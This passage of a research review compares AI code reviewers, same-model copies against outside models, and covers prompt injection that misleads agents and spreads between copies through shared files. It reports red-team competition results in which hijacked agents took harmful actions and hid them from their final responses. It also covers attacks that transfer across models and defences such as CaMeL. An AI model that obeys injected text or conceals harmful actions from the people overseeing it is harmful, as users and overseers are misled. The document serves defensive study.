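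| Outcome | Copy of the writer | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers rejected (recall) | 41 of 48 (85%) | 27 of 48 (56%) |
| Correct answers rejected | 18 of 52 (35%) | 1 of 52 (2%) |
| Share of accepted answers that were wrong | 7 of 41 (17%) | 21 of 72 (29%) |
| Share of rejected answers that were wrong | 41 of 59 (69%) | 27 of 28 (96%) |
| Final accuracy after revision | 58% | 64% |

The copy caught the most errors, which is evidence that shared weights do not always make a reviewer lenient. But it also rejected a third of the correct answers. Reviews by gpt-oss-20b, an outside reviewer, led to 12 repaired answers and no spoiled ones, which raised accuracy from 52% to 64%. The copy's reviews led to 9 repaired answers and 3 spoiled ones, which raised accuracy to 58%, but this gain was not significant. The difference between 58% and 64% was not significant either (p = 0.238), so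 the experiment does not establish that the outside reviewer leads to better final answers than the copy.

The copy's false rejections did little damage because the writer usually kept its answer. It changed its answer after only 3 of the 18, and all three became wrong. If it had made all 18 answers wrong, its accuracy would have fallen to 43%, below the level without any review.

Tanveer concludes that a reviewer's precision should matter more than its detection rate. That makes sense when rejected work goes back to the same writer, which may not be able to repair it. But the copy's approvals were more reliable, since 17% of the answers it accepted were wrong, compared with 29% for gpt-oss-20b. An insurer that installs approved programs and sends rejected ones to a human expert might therefore prefer the copy, if it can pay the expert to review the false alarms.

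This comparison may overstate gpt-oss-20b's miss rate, because Tanveer counted its sixteen unreadable reviews as acceptances. The weakest reviewer, Llama-3.1-8B, rejected only two answers and changed none, but doubled the number of tokens used.

### A strong copy and a weaker outsider

In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each wrote programs for the same 116 contest problems, and each then reviewed its own programs and the other's. The reviewer saw the problem and the draft program but could not run it. It had to submit a final version, either unchanged or corrected, which was then run against hidden tests.

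| Writer | Reviewer | Drafts that passed | Passed after review | Failing drafts fixed | Working drafts broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 84.5% | 21 of 33 | 6 of 83 |
| GPT-5.5 | Claude | 71.6% | 89.7% | 26 of 33 | 5 of 83 |
| Claude | Claude | 91.4% | 91.4% | 3 of 10 | 3 of 106 |
| Claude | GPT-5.5 | 91.4% | 82.8% | 3 of 10 | 13 of 106 |

When GPT-5.5's drafts were reviewed, a fresh copy of GPT-5.5 achieved most of the improvement that Claude did. GPT-5.5 made Claude's drafts worse overall, breaking four working programs for every faulty one it fixed. In one case it replaced a correct method for finding a running median with one that failed. The instructions probably encouraged this, since the reviewer always had to submit a program and never had to decide first whether the draft needed changing.

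Claude's remaining errors were harder for both reviewers, each of which fixed only three of the ten. This suggests that Claude did poorly at reviewing its own work more because those errors were difficult than because the writer and reviewer shared weights, although ten drafts are too few to be sure. No arrangement with a reviewer beat Claude working alone. If a developer has access to the stronger model, the simplest improvement may be to have it write the program.

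Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, covered far more models, 37 in all, on nine sets of tasks. They measured a reviewer's value by its verifier gain,

gain = share of approved answers that are correct − share of all answers that are correct.

In the earlier theoretical example, the lenient reviewer's approval raised the chance that a program is correct from 90% to 91.4%, a gain of 1.4 percentage points. The strict reviewer's gain was 7.7 points. Lu and colleagues found that models gained least from checking their own answers, more from checking answers from related models, and most from checking answers from models in other families. Models that were better at solving the tasks were more likely to approve wrong answers from themselves or related models.

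Part of this pattern may arise because the errors were not comparable, since the other families included small models that made many easy mistakes.

Another explanation is that strong models check their own answers before anyone reviews them, so a copy only repeats a check that the writer has made. Lu and colleagues searched the solutions for phrases such as "let me check" and found them in 96% of answers by Qwen3 models and 73% by DeepSeek models, but in only 1–2% by the older Llama3 and Qwen2.5. Xiang and colleagues suspect the same of Claude, which spent more than twice as long on each draft as GPT-5.5.

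These results are more consistent with the claim that a copy usually adds less assurance than an equally capable different model, though a clearly weaker model can be worse than a copy. They do not support the general claim that a copy gives far less assurance than a different model. Even the narrower claim is provisional, because the papers by Song and Tanveer are single-author preprints that each used only one writer model, and Xiang and colleagues tested only one pair of models.

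### Rules the reviewers did not know

A different model can correct a shared misconception only if it knows the relevant fact. In another preprint, the independent researcher Zietsman (2026) examined this in three small experiments, each using five short Python functions with one planted bug per function. Models reviewed every function five times without a specification. For comparison, Zietsman ran executable specifications, which are examples of required behaviour that a computer can check automatically. For instance, a specification might require the second page of a ten-item list, with five items per page, to show items 6 to 10.

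The first experiment used textbook bugs, and Claude found all of them in every run. One bug involved the leap-year rule for century years, so the copies in the insurer's story are less knowledgeable than a real model.

The second used conventions from particular trades. Claude again found three of the five bugs in every run, including an insurance premium calculated with a fixed 365-day year, and it found a fourth in four of the five runs. It never noticed that a function interpolated interest rates linearly, where the bond market uses a logarithmic method. Each time, it raised an unrelated concern about sorting and declared the code correct.

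Zietsman used four reviewers in the third experiment. Two of them, including Amazon Q, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, were from Anthropic's model family. Each number is the count of runs, out of five, in which that reviewer found the bug.

| Planted bug | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini | Amazon Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped reserve-fuel times for jet and piston aircraft | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
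| Wrong boundary of the trading day for natural gas | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Cause-of-injury code accepted as the principal diagnosis | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong check digit in a ship's identification number | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Wrong electricity cost | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The planted bug swapped the reserve fuel requirements in international rules, which are 30 minutes for jets and 45 for piston aircraft. In all five runs, Claude stated the swapped values as the official rule and defended the code, while Gemini found the mistake every time. Claude's runs shared the same misconception, so asking more copies would have produced further confident approvals.

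Changing the model did not help with the medical rule that codes for the external cause of an injury cannot be the principal diagnosis. None of the four reviewers noticed in any run that the function broke this rule, so a panel of all four would have approved the function unanimously.

The executable specifications caught all fifteen bugs, but this comparison favours them heavily because, as Zietsman acknowledges, each specification targeted a defect whose location its author already knew. In normal work, somebody has to think of the right case before anyone knows the code gets it wrong. In a fair comparison, people would write the specifications from the rules alone, and the experimenter would measure how many unplanted errors those specifications catch.

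The specifications also contained information that the reviewers lacked. In a first version of the second experiment, comments in the code stated each convention, and Zietsman removed them because Claude could compare the code with the comments. Some of the benefit of specifications therefore comes from supplying the rule, which an organisation could also give to a reviewer in plain words. Another advantage is that the result of running a specification does not depend on what a reviewer believes or notices.

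### Tests that a model writes

As in the insurer's story, a copy that writes a test may build its own false belief into the expected answers.

In *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured how well model-written tests catch faulty programs, using 1,840 contest problems with about 37 faulty human-written programs each. When a model wrote 50 complete tests per problem, many were invalid, and the tests often caught fewer than 60% of the faulty programs. Model-written programs also passed tests written by the same model much more easily than they passed the official tests.

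These tests caught every known faulty program for 11.3% of problems from the contest site AtCoder. A second method did so for 23.4%, using software to generate random inputs and a correct reference program to supply the expected answers. The two methods also chose their inputs differently, so the reference answers may account for only part of the improvement.

More tests of the same kind bring diminishing returns, for the same reason that more copies do. If each test catches a given fault with probability p, and the tests' successes have an average correlation ρ, Ma and colleagues estimate that even an unlimited number of tests will catch it with a probability of only about

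1 − (1 − p)^(1/ρ).

With p = 0.05 and ρ = 0.1, the limit is 40%. A different kind of test, such as one for extreme values, can lower the correlation and so raise the limit. Ma and colleagues got much better results by having a model study correct and faulty human-written programs before it wrote tests. These tests caught 90.6% of the faulty programs, but they caught every known faulty program for only about a third of the problems.

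Tools, like tests, can help a copy by supplying information that is not in its weights. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) planted 357 errors in 30 scientific preprints and compared twelve reviewing systems. On the astrophysics papers, Claude Code, which can run programs, found more mathematical and numerical errors than a single call to Claude. A system that had to retrieve the cited papers found the most citation errors by a large margin. For these errors, letting the reviewer run programs or retrieve papers may help more than replacing it with another model.

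### People as reviewers

Human review would be especially valuable if people's mistakes were more varied than models' mistakes. Ma and colleagues found that errors in model-written programs clustered tightly, while errors in human-written programs were widely spread. But their finding is about people writing programs, and people reviewing them may still overlook the same things.

The earlier calculation from the railway-signalling experiment provides some direct evidence that human reviewers' misses are correlated too. Two students checking code separately would both miss 24.4% of the faults, compared with about 18% if their misses were independent, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.26. The totals from Song's first run give a correlation of about 0.31 between the misses of the fresh copy and GPT-5.4. For the pair of fresh copies, it was between 0.35 and 0.49, depending on which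 later run supplied the second review. The order of these correlations is more believable than their exact values, because the tasks were very different and the student experiment had only sixteen faults.

In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) compared human and AI reviews of papers submitted to a large machine-learning conference. They converted each review into a list of numbers representing its content and measured how similar the reviews of the same paper were. Similarity averaged 0.81 among human reviews and 0.88 among AI reviews, where 1 is the maximum. The AI reviewers' scores correlated at 0.49 with one another but only 0.15 with human scores.

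More varied reviews can cover more faults, but this experiment didn't count the faults that reviewers missed. Some of the variation among human reviews is also noise. Baumann and colleagues cite an earlier conference experiment in which a paper's outcome depended heavily on which reviewers it got.

When researchers plant errors, people often find fewer of them than models do. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) had contractors hide subtle bugs in code written by ChatGPT. Other contractors, with a median of five years' Python experience, reviewed the code. They could run it and took about 50 minutes per example, yet both ChatGPT and CriticGPT, a version trained to criticise code, caught substantially more of the bugs. The two models started from the same weights before their final training, so they were useful critics despite being closely related.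 But people had inserted the bugs, so again the models were not reviewing their own misconceptions.

McAleese and colleagues attribute the human reviewers' result mainly to their shorter reviews, but also to their unfamiliarity with particular software libraries and the difficulty of the bugs. They think some people could outperform the models they tested. Scientific reviewers do not necessarily do better. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) cites a conference experiment in which only one of 79 human reviews identified a planted flaw that GPT-4 could identify.

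Models can also miss most planted errors. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, inserted 145 contradictions and other detectable errors into 55 papers. Two open-weight models found 12.1% of them, and 22.2% when explicitly told to cross-check. Alharbi compared the models with people only on the scores they gave papers. The models gave similar, high scores to good and bad papers, whereas human scores separated them clearly. People may be better judges of a paper's overall quality even when they overlook a specific error.

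How much a person adds to a review depends on whether they see the AI's review first. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), 29 professional developers reviewed programs with and without an AI's review to start from. They accepted most of the AI's findings as valid and tended to focus on the places it had marked instead of searching the rest of the code.

Contractors in the CriticGPT experiment behaved similarly. When they received a model's comments in advance, they often kept or deleted those comments but less often added their own, so they acted partly as a filter. The reviews they produced with the model were still more thorough than reviews by people alone, and contained fewer invented bugs than the model's own reviews.

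A second reviewer who checks only the first reviewer's findings cannot find the faults the first one missed. Suppose an AI and a person each miss 40% of faults, and their misses are independent when they work separately. Together they miss 16%. If the person reads the AI's review first and examines only the places it marked, the pair misses at least 40%, and more if the person wrongly dismisses some of the AI's findings. The insurer can keep the benefit of a second search by having its expert record an initial review before reading the AI's comments.

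## Experiments on prompt injection that reaches several copies

The reviewers compared so far had to find errors, but nobody had planted text to influence them. An attacker can do this through prompt injection, which works because the model receives the user's instructions and the planted text in one context and cannot reliably tell them apart. When the planted text is in data such as an email, a website or a code repository, the attack is called indirect prompt injection. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, a post by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also calls it agent hijacking.

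### Two routes to the reviewer

Wording that misled an agent may also mislead a reviewer with the same weights, and it can reach the reviewer in two ways. In common exposure, both copies read the poisoned source. In onward transmission, only the agent reads the source, but it then writes something that misleads the reviewer. Keeping the reviewer away from the original source prevents common exposure but not onward transmission.

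What matters for the value of the review is the probability that the text misleads the reviewer, given that it misled the agent. Eckhardt and Lee's reasoning applies if x now stands for an injected text. Let θ_A(x) be the proportion of runs in which x misleads the agent, and θ_R(x) the proportion in which it misleads the reviewer. If both read the text and make separate random draws, then

P(x misleads reviewer | x misled agent) = E[θ_A·θ_R] / E[θ_A],

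averaged over the texts that attackers try.

Suppose 990 of 1,000 texts never mislead a model and the other ten mislead it half the time. A randomly chosen text misleads a copy 0.5% of the time. But a text that has misled one copy must be one of the ten, so it also misleads a second copy in the same position 50% of the time. An attacker with access to the model can find those ten in advance and use only them.

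However, the reviewer may be less vulnerable to the injection than the agent. If it is instructed to treat everything in the file as evidence and never as orders, the ten texts might mislead it only 10% of the time, which would lower the conditional probability to 10%. Text meant to make an agent send money also has little effect on a reviewer that can only read. And if the reviewer doesn't see the emails the agent read, an injection in them can reach it only through the agent's output. None of this guarantees a rejection, since a reviewer can approve the harmful result without obeying the injection, as in the tests of self-attribution bias on patches that had followed planted comments.

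Adding copies lowers the risk from prompt injection when all of them must approve an action, but raises it when any one of them can act alone. If an injected text works half the time, independently on each run, it misleads both an agent and its reviewer 25% of the time, but at least one of five sub-agents 97% of the time.

### The same text on a second run

The best data on repeated runs come from a public competition in which people attacked AI agents for prize money. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports about 272,000 attempts by 464 participants against 13 models. To succeed, an attack had to make the agent take a harmful action and, in nearly all scenarios, leave no sign of this in the agent's final response. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

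The researchers then reran 2,679 of the successful attacks. For each Claude and GPT model, at least half of the attacks that had worked on it worked again. For Claude Opus 4.5, this repeat rate is about a hundred times the success rate of an ordinary attempt. A low success rate therefore means that attackers seldom mislead the first copy, but it is a very poor predictor of whether a text that has misled one copy will mislead a second. The reruns used the same scenario and task, so the repeat rate applies to a second copy doing the same job as the first. A reviewer with different instructions might do better.

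The requirement to leave no sign matters especially for delegation, because a parent agent normally gets only the sub-agent's final message. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and in about 53% of those cases its final response also met the criteria for concealment. Claude Opus 4.5's final response met them in 24% of the cases where it took the harmful action. A parent that relies on the final message would probably miss many of these attacks, even if nothing in the message misled the parent itself.

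Newer models resist injection better, but not uniformly. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) reports that single attempts against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time, and that attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 20.0% of the time. If each attempt had an independent 3.1% chance of success, at least one of 15 would have succeeded 38% of the time. The lower figure suggests that some cases were much easier to attack than others, which is when copies fail together. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time against Claude Opus 5 and 43.9% of the time against Luna, a less capable variant of GPT-5.6. A developer who uses a weaker variant to read outside documents may therefore be exposing the most vulnerable part of the system.

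### Where another model helps

An earlier competition, in March and April 2025, showed that attacks that work on one model can also work on others. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports 1.8 million attempts by almost 2,000 participants against 22 models. Indirect injections succeeded 27.1% of the time, compared with 5.7% for attacks made directly in the chat. Models from the same family or developer tended to have similar weaknesses, and the paper warns of correlated failures across different AI systems. In *Current State of AI Agent Security*, a talk about these results, Zou put the share of attacks that work on other models at 15–50%.

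In the 2026 reruns, the share of attacks that transferred between two models depended on which model they had first succeeded against. Each row of the table below shows what share of the attacks that succeeded against the first model also succeeded on a second run or on another model.

| First model | Second reader | Attacks that also worked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 again | At least 50% |
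| Claude Opus 4.5 | Each of the other models | 44–81% |
| GPT-5 or GPT-5.1 | The same model again | At least 50% |
| GPT-5 or GPT-5.1 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 1–5% |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | Claude Opus 4.5 | 0% |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1% |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | More vulnerable models | 25–64% |

If the agent runs on GPT-5, the same text is far less likely to mislead both the agent and its reviewer when the reviewer is Claude Opus 4.5 rather than another copy of GPT-5. For an agent that runs on Claude Opus 4.5, switching to a different model as reviewer might not help, or might make things worse, because text that defeats the most resistant model usually defeats weaker ones too. The rerun included only 44 attacks on Claude Opus 4.5, so the rates for that model are imprecise. Participants could also adapt an attack that had worked on one model for use on another, which may have made transfer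 look more common.

Vulnerability can also differ a great deal between versions from the same developer. Attacks from the full set succeeded 16% of the time against Gemini 3 Pro, compared with 45% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. The gap exists partly because participants developed some of the attacks against the older model and none against the newer one.

The evidence is mixed on whether changing only their roles protects copies from the same attack. Dziemian and colleagues listed the three most successful strategies against each of three kinds of agent, which used software tools, wrote code or operated a computer screen. Only one strategy appeared on more than one list, which suggests that text aimed at one kind of agent often works less well on another. But they also found a group of 63 nearly identical attacks that together succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models. Giving a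 reviewer a different task offers little protection against such attacks.

An attacker who knows which two models a system uses can also look for a text that defeats both. Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, measure how easy this is for a whole pool of models:

systemic robustness = fewest inputs that together defeat a chosen share of the pool / number of models in the pool.

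Suppose an attacker wants to defeat eight of ten models. If one input defeats five and another defeats three more, two inputs are enough and the score is 0.2. If each input defeats only one model, the attacker needs eight inputs and the score is 0.8.

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues estimated lower scores for pools of language models after distillation, in which developers train one model on another's outputs. The parent models were DeepSeek-R1 and a version of Claude Opus. In a smaller test, they trained 20 image classifiers on one teacher's labels for handwritten digits. An attacker then needed fewer distinct attacks to defeat 85% of the classifiers, although the success rate against individual classifiers hardly changed. Their attacker can see inside the models, which an outsider planting text in an email usually can't. Still, the result is a reason to ask what a second model was trained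 on before assuming that the same attacks won't work on it.

Using a different model as the reviewer protects better against a reused text than against an attacker who writes a new one. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) trained a language model to attack one target and found that it could attack several frontier models it had not been trained against.

### Spread from one copy to the next

As early as 2024, Donghyun Lee and Mo Tiwari showed that an injected text could make agents pass it on to other agents. *Prompt Injection 2.0* (2025) summarises their finding that the text spread through agents' ordinary messages, much like an infection. More recent experiments have measured how far such texts spread and tested what stops them.

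*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) simulated office and household settings in which each person had an AI assistant with a private memory. All the assistants in a simulation were copies of the same model. They could not message one another and were connected only through files their users exchanged. The experiment began with one poisoned file. To spread, the injected text had to enter an assistant's memory, reappear in a file the assistant later wrote for an unrelated task, and enter the memory of the next assistant to read that file.

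| Model | Adopts the attacker's goal after reading an infected file | Chain continues for another step | Assistants reached in groups of 3–12 | Assistants reached in groups of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 69% | 71% | 38% | 60–80% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 76% | 84% | 47% | 77–97% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 94% | 93% | 85% | 90–100% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 100% | 98% | 98% | 90–100% |

The first column of figures comes closest to the probability that a reviewer is misled once a hijacked copy has passed the text on. Its high values suggest that separate conversations and users give little protection once a copy reads the text. The infection spread more slowly than these rates suggest because infected assistants often wrote clean files. In the smaller groups, clean assistants came across an infected file only 18–55% of the times they read. The groups of 30 started from three poisoned files. In those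 groups, the most prolific fifth of infected assistants caused 69% of transmissions, and in one simulation a single file caused 22 of the 30 infections.

Several conditions favoured the attacker. The main version of the attack used an outside server that restored the text at each step. Without the server, the text degraded as assistants paraphrased it. The researchers also developed the attack separately for each model. They needed 4,002 trial jobs for GPT-5.6 Luna. They stopped work on Grok 4.6 after 571 because of the cost, and by then the attack reached a second assistant about 20% of the time. No simulation mixed models, so the experiment cannot show how much of the spread depended on the assistants being copies.

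*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) suggests that how well a message spreads between agents can depend heavily on the model. The experiments started with an agent whose instructions already contained a self-spreading message and tested whether it could persuade other agents to adopt the message and pass it on. Some messages promoted an ideology, and others asked for an action such as installing software from an unknown source. Messages developed on Claude Haiku 4.5 spread at roughly the same rate among GPT-5.4 agents, but Claude Sonnet 4.6, from the same developer as Haiku, refused to pass them on and warned the other agent instead. A single Sonnet agent in a chain could stop the spread.

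The infection rate also depended on where an agent had stored the message. Agents that had stored it in a file loaded into their standing instructions infected the next agent 55% of the time. The rate was 17% for agents that had stored it in another file, mostly because they did not bring it up. Agents with a coding task were harder to infect than idle ones, partly because infected agents worked on the task instead of passing the message on. Presenting the exchange as social media also made agents more suspicious.

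A short warning about self-spreading ideas in an agent's standing instructions had the largest effect. Warned agents were almost completely immune, and the researchers failed to develop messages that overcame the warning. In many cases the warned agent persuaded the infected one to remove the message. Instructions can thus make copies with the same weights respond very differently to an injection, although they can do little about a false belief.

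The warning was tested against messages designed to spread, so it may not work as well against an inconspicuous instruction to approve one program. Finding an attack on GPT-5.6 Luna took 4,002 jobs, so a failed search for an attack does not prove that a model is immune.

Evidence of spread outside the laboratory is limited. Papadopoulos and colleagues found several attempts on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, but none was very successful. *Share-Borne AI Virus* cites an OpenAI report that self-copying injections emerged during adversarial training of OpenAI's models, with no observed effect outside simulated tools.

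### Keeping untrusted text from the instance that decides

Dziemian and colleagues conclude that training models to resist injection is not enough, and call for systems that keep untrusted text from controlling what an agent does. A prominent example is CaMeL, a 2025 design described in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025). One instance reads only the user's request and writes a plan. Another reads the untrusted material but has no tools. A conventional program carries out the plan, tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks every tool call against a policy. For example, if an email contains a false recipient's address, the program can refuse to send private data there, even if the instance that read the email treated the address as genuine.

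The planner in this division of labour could be a copy of the reader, because its protection comes from never seeing the attacker's words. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all injections in tests on AgentDojo, a collection of simulated agent tasks, while task performance remained comparable. Results from a fixed test usually deserve caution because attackers can adapt to a defence, but this concern is weaker here than for a trained model, since the policy check does not depend on a model recognising an attack.

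The design also requires somebody to write policies that block harmful actions without blocking useful ones, and planning in advance works poorly when the next step depends on what a document says. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) adds that the plan interpreter inherits Python features that make plans hard to analyse before they run, which prevents strong guarantees about where information will flow. The reader can still return a false value, such as a wrong date or amount, that no policy forbids.

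Simpler barriers can stop particular steps of an attack. In *Share-Borne AI Virus*, a classifier checked whether an instruction about to enter an assistant's memory seemed to come from someone other than the user. It caught every infected memory from the main attack, which had not been adapted to evade it, but also flagged 4 of 24 harmless memories that resembled instructions. A list of approved network destinations would have blocked connections to the outside server.

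A code reviewer cannot avoid all untrusted text, because it must read the code. The insurer can remove comments before the review and withhold the emails and web pages that the writer consulted, but the reviewer then loses any useful explanations they contained. Testing the program against known bills has a further advantage, because the software that compares the results does not interpret comments, so an instruction planted in a comment cannot make it pass the program.

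## Experiments and field reports on errors passed down a chain of delegation

An error can also pass from one agent to the next without an attacker, and it may look better supported after each step. In the insurer's story, the parent's brief told the sub-agents to "count 365 days for every year". Suppose the sub-agent that writes the program also tests it on 40 old policies, and works out the expected bills using the same 365-day rule. All 40 tests pass, and the sub-agent reports to the parent that the program counts 365 days a year and bills all 40 policies correctly.

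The parent wrote the premise, perhaps from a guess. Now that another agent has returned it with a test result, the parent may take this as confirmation. If it tells the insurer that a second agent has checked the day count, the insurer will believe that both agents examined the rule, when neither did.

A sub-agent's report supports a claim only if the sub-agent would have been less likely to write it if the claim were false. Suppose the parent starts out 90% sure that 365 is right. A sub-agent that follows its brief will repeat the number whether or not it is right, so the parent should still be 90% sure. If the parent instead treats the report as an independent judgement that is right 90% of the time, it will become 0.9² / (0.9² + 0.1²) = 98.8% sure. Two such reports would make it 99.9% sure.

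A sub-agent can object to its brief, but a copy that shares the false belief about century years has no reason to. More capable models may not object more often either. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026), a position paper, reports that large models reached near-total consensus with almost no error correction, while small models stayed more independent. It attributes this to capable models writing more persuasive reasons, which makes other agents more likely to defer to them.

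### Errors that persist in notes

Agents on long projects often keep notes for later instances, which start without the earlier conversation. If the parent agent writes "365 days per year, tested" in those notes, an instance that starts a week later will probably treat the rule as settled, because it cannot see that the rule began as a guess.

Review in a fresh session helps less here, because the fresh copy also reads the notes, as does a reviewer model from another developer if it works in the same project. Correcting the code may not be enough, since a later instance that trusts the notes could change it back. A note is safer if it names the source of each rule, such as a clause in the insurer's contract, so that a later reader can check the rule.

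*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (February 2026), by the Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini, describes a large project that depended on such notes. Sixteen copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the compiler. Each session started with no context, so Carlini told the agents to maintain detailed progress files. When stuck on a bug, they often kept a list of failed approaches. A wrong entry in such a list could stop later agents from trying an approach that works, but Carlini does not report a case of this.

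### Six hand-offs

Small error rates add up along a chain. Suppose a task passes through six hand-offs, and each one introduces a new error with probability 3%. Without review, the probability that the chain contains at least one error is 1 − 0.97⁶, or 16.7%. If a reviewer checks every hand-off and catches a share c of the errors, the probability becomes

1 − (1 − 0.03 × (1 − c))⁶.

| Review at each hand-off | Chains with at least one error |
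|---|---|
| None | 16.7% |
| A copy that catches 20% of errors | 13.6% |
| A reviewer that catches 70% of errors | 5.3% |

The copy in this example has the same 80% miss rate as the lenient reviewer in the theoretical examples, and six of its reviews prevent fewer than one in five of the faulty chains.

The calculation assumes that errors at different hand-offs are independent, that the reviewer is equally likely to catch each one, and that corrections cause no new errors. It also assumes that an error stays in the work once its reviewer has missed it. In practice, a later agent may notice the error, or may build so much on it that it becomes harder to see.

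Review can also interrupt error-free chains, which the table doesn't show. A reviewer that wrongly rejects 5% of correct work will interrupt 26% of error-free chains at least once.

### Why correlation helps a series and harms a check

In engineering, components are in series if the system fails when any one of them fails, and redundant if it fails only when all of them fail. Six successive hand-offs form a series, while a writer and a reviewer are meant to be redundant. When failures are positively correlated, a series is more likely to work and a redundant pair is less likely to work.

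Eckhardt and Lee's formula already covers the redundant pair. For the series, let θ be the probability of an error at each step, and let it vary from task to task. If errors are independent once the task is fixed, then

P(at least one error in n steps) = 1 − E[(1 − θ)ⁿ] ≤ 1 − (1 − E[θ])ⁿ.

The inequality arises because errors cluster on the difficult tasks, so more of the other tasks get through all six steps without an error. The table compares three cases, each with an average error rate of 3% per step.

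| How errors are distributed | At least one error in six steps | Two agents both err |
|---|---|---|
| Every task has a 3% error rate | 16.7% | 0.09% |
| One task in ten has a 21% error rate, the rest 1% | 12.8% | 0.45% |
| 3% of tasks always cause errors, the rest never do | 3.0% | 3.0% |

The average number of errors per chain is 0.18 in every row. Correlation therefore concentrates the errors in fewer chains, which may make the failures more serious.

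For copies, the harmful correlation between writer and reviewer is probably stronger than the helpful correlation between steps of a chain. The writer and reviewer of a date routine face the same problem, so a false belief about century years affects both. The six steps of a chain usually pose different problems, so a copy that gets the date routine wrong may still format the invoices correctly.

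### What "error amplification" measures

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how errors grow when several agents share a task. (A different Kim and colleagues compared models' wrong answers to multiple-choice questions.) In the first version of the paper, from December 2025, they tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on four sets of tasks. Each model worked alone and in four kinds of team. In the first kind, the agents could not communicate and the system only combined their results. In the second, a coordinator handed out the work and checked what came back. In the third, the agents debated as equals. The fourth had a coordinator but also allowed some direct exchange between agents. Each team had the same total text budget as a single agent.

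The paper defined error amplification as a team's probability of failure divided by a single agent's. It reported a factor of 17.2 for unconnected agents and 4.4 for agents under a coordinator. These numbers do not fit the definition, because the single agents failed 53.4% of the time and 17.2 times that rate is more than 900%. The paper's success rates give much smaller ratios.

| Arrangement | Tasks failed | Failure rate relative to one agent | Reported error amplification |
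|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 53.4% | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Unconnected agents | 63.0% | 1.18 | 17.2 |
| Agents under a coordinator | 53.7% | 1.01 | 4.4 |
| Agents that debate | 52.3% | 0.98 | 7.8 |
| Coordinator with direct exchange | 54.8% | 1.03 | 5.1 |

A theorem in *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) leads to the same conclusion. If n agents each make an error with probability p, and the result fails when any error survives, the probability of failure is at most np, or n times a single agent's failure rate. The theorem assumes independent errors, but the limit also holds for correlated ones, because the probability that at least one of several events occurs is at most the sum of their probabilities. The teams in the main experiment had at most four agents, so under this limit their failure rate could not be 17.2 times a single agent's. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* nevertheless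 cites both reported factors.

The current version of the paper covers 260 configurations and six sets of tasks. It keeps the figures of 17.2 and 4.4 but calls the measure "trace-level" error amplification, which suggests that it counts errors in the agents' working records rather than failed tasks. The factor of 17.2 therefore does not establish a seventeenfold risk of failure. The new abstract omits both figures and makes only the better-supported claim that teams without central verification tend to propagate errors more.

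The first version also compared factual error rates, which give a more believable estimate of what checking achieved. Unconnected agents had a 4.6% higher error rate than a single agent, while teams with some form of checking had a rate 22.7% lower on average. Coordinators helped most with omissions of something established earlier, which fell to 8.3% from 15.8–25.2% for single agents. They helped less with accumulated numerical errors, which fell to 18.3% from 20.9–24.1%.

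Each team in the main experiment consisted of copies of a single model in different roles, since the 180 configurations reported in the first version are exactly nine models times five arrangements times four sets of tasks. The 22.7% reduction is therefore partly a result of copies checking copies, although dividing up the task may also have contributed.

In a smaller experiment, Kim and colleagues mixed strong and weak models from the same developer. Mixed teams that debated did about as well as teams of strong models, or better. Putting a weak model in charge of strong sub-agents raised the success rate from 0.32 to 0.42 with Anthropic's models but lowered it with OpenAI's and Google's. No team combined models from different developers, so the experiment doesn't show whether unrelated models would pass on fewer errors than copies.

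The kind of task mattered far more than the average results suggest. On financial analysis, where agents could examine revenue and costs separately, a coordinator raised the success rate from 0.349 to 0.631. On a planning task set in the game Minecraft, using unconnected agents lowered the success rate from 0.568 to 0.170. Each action in that task changes the materials available for the next one, which resembles a chain of delegation. Part of the drop probably came instead from dividing a fixed budget, which left each agent less for reasoning.

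### A document edited by twenty copies

*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) measured the damage to a document when a model edited it 20 times, each time in a new session. Only the working documents passed from one session to the next, so each fresh copy of the model received its predecessors' errors without a record of how they arose.

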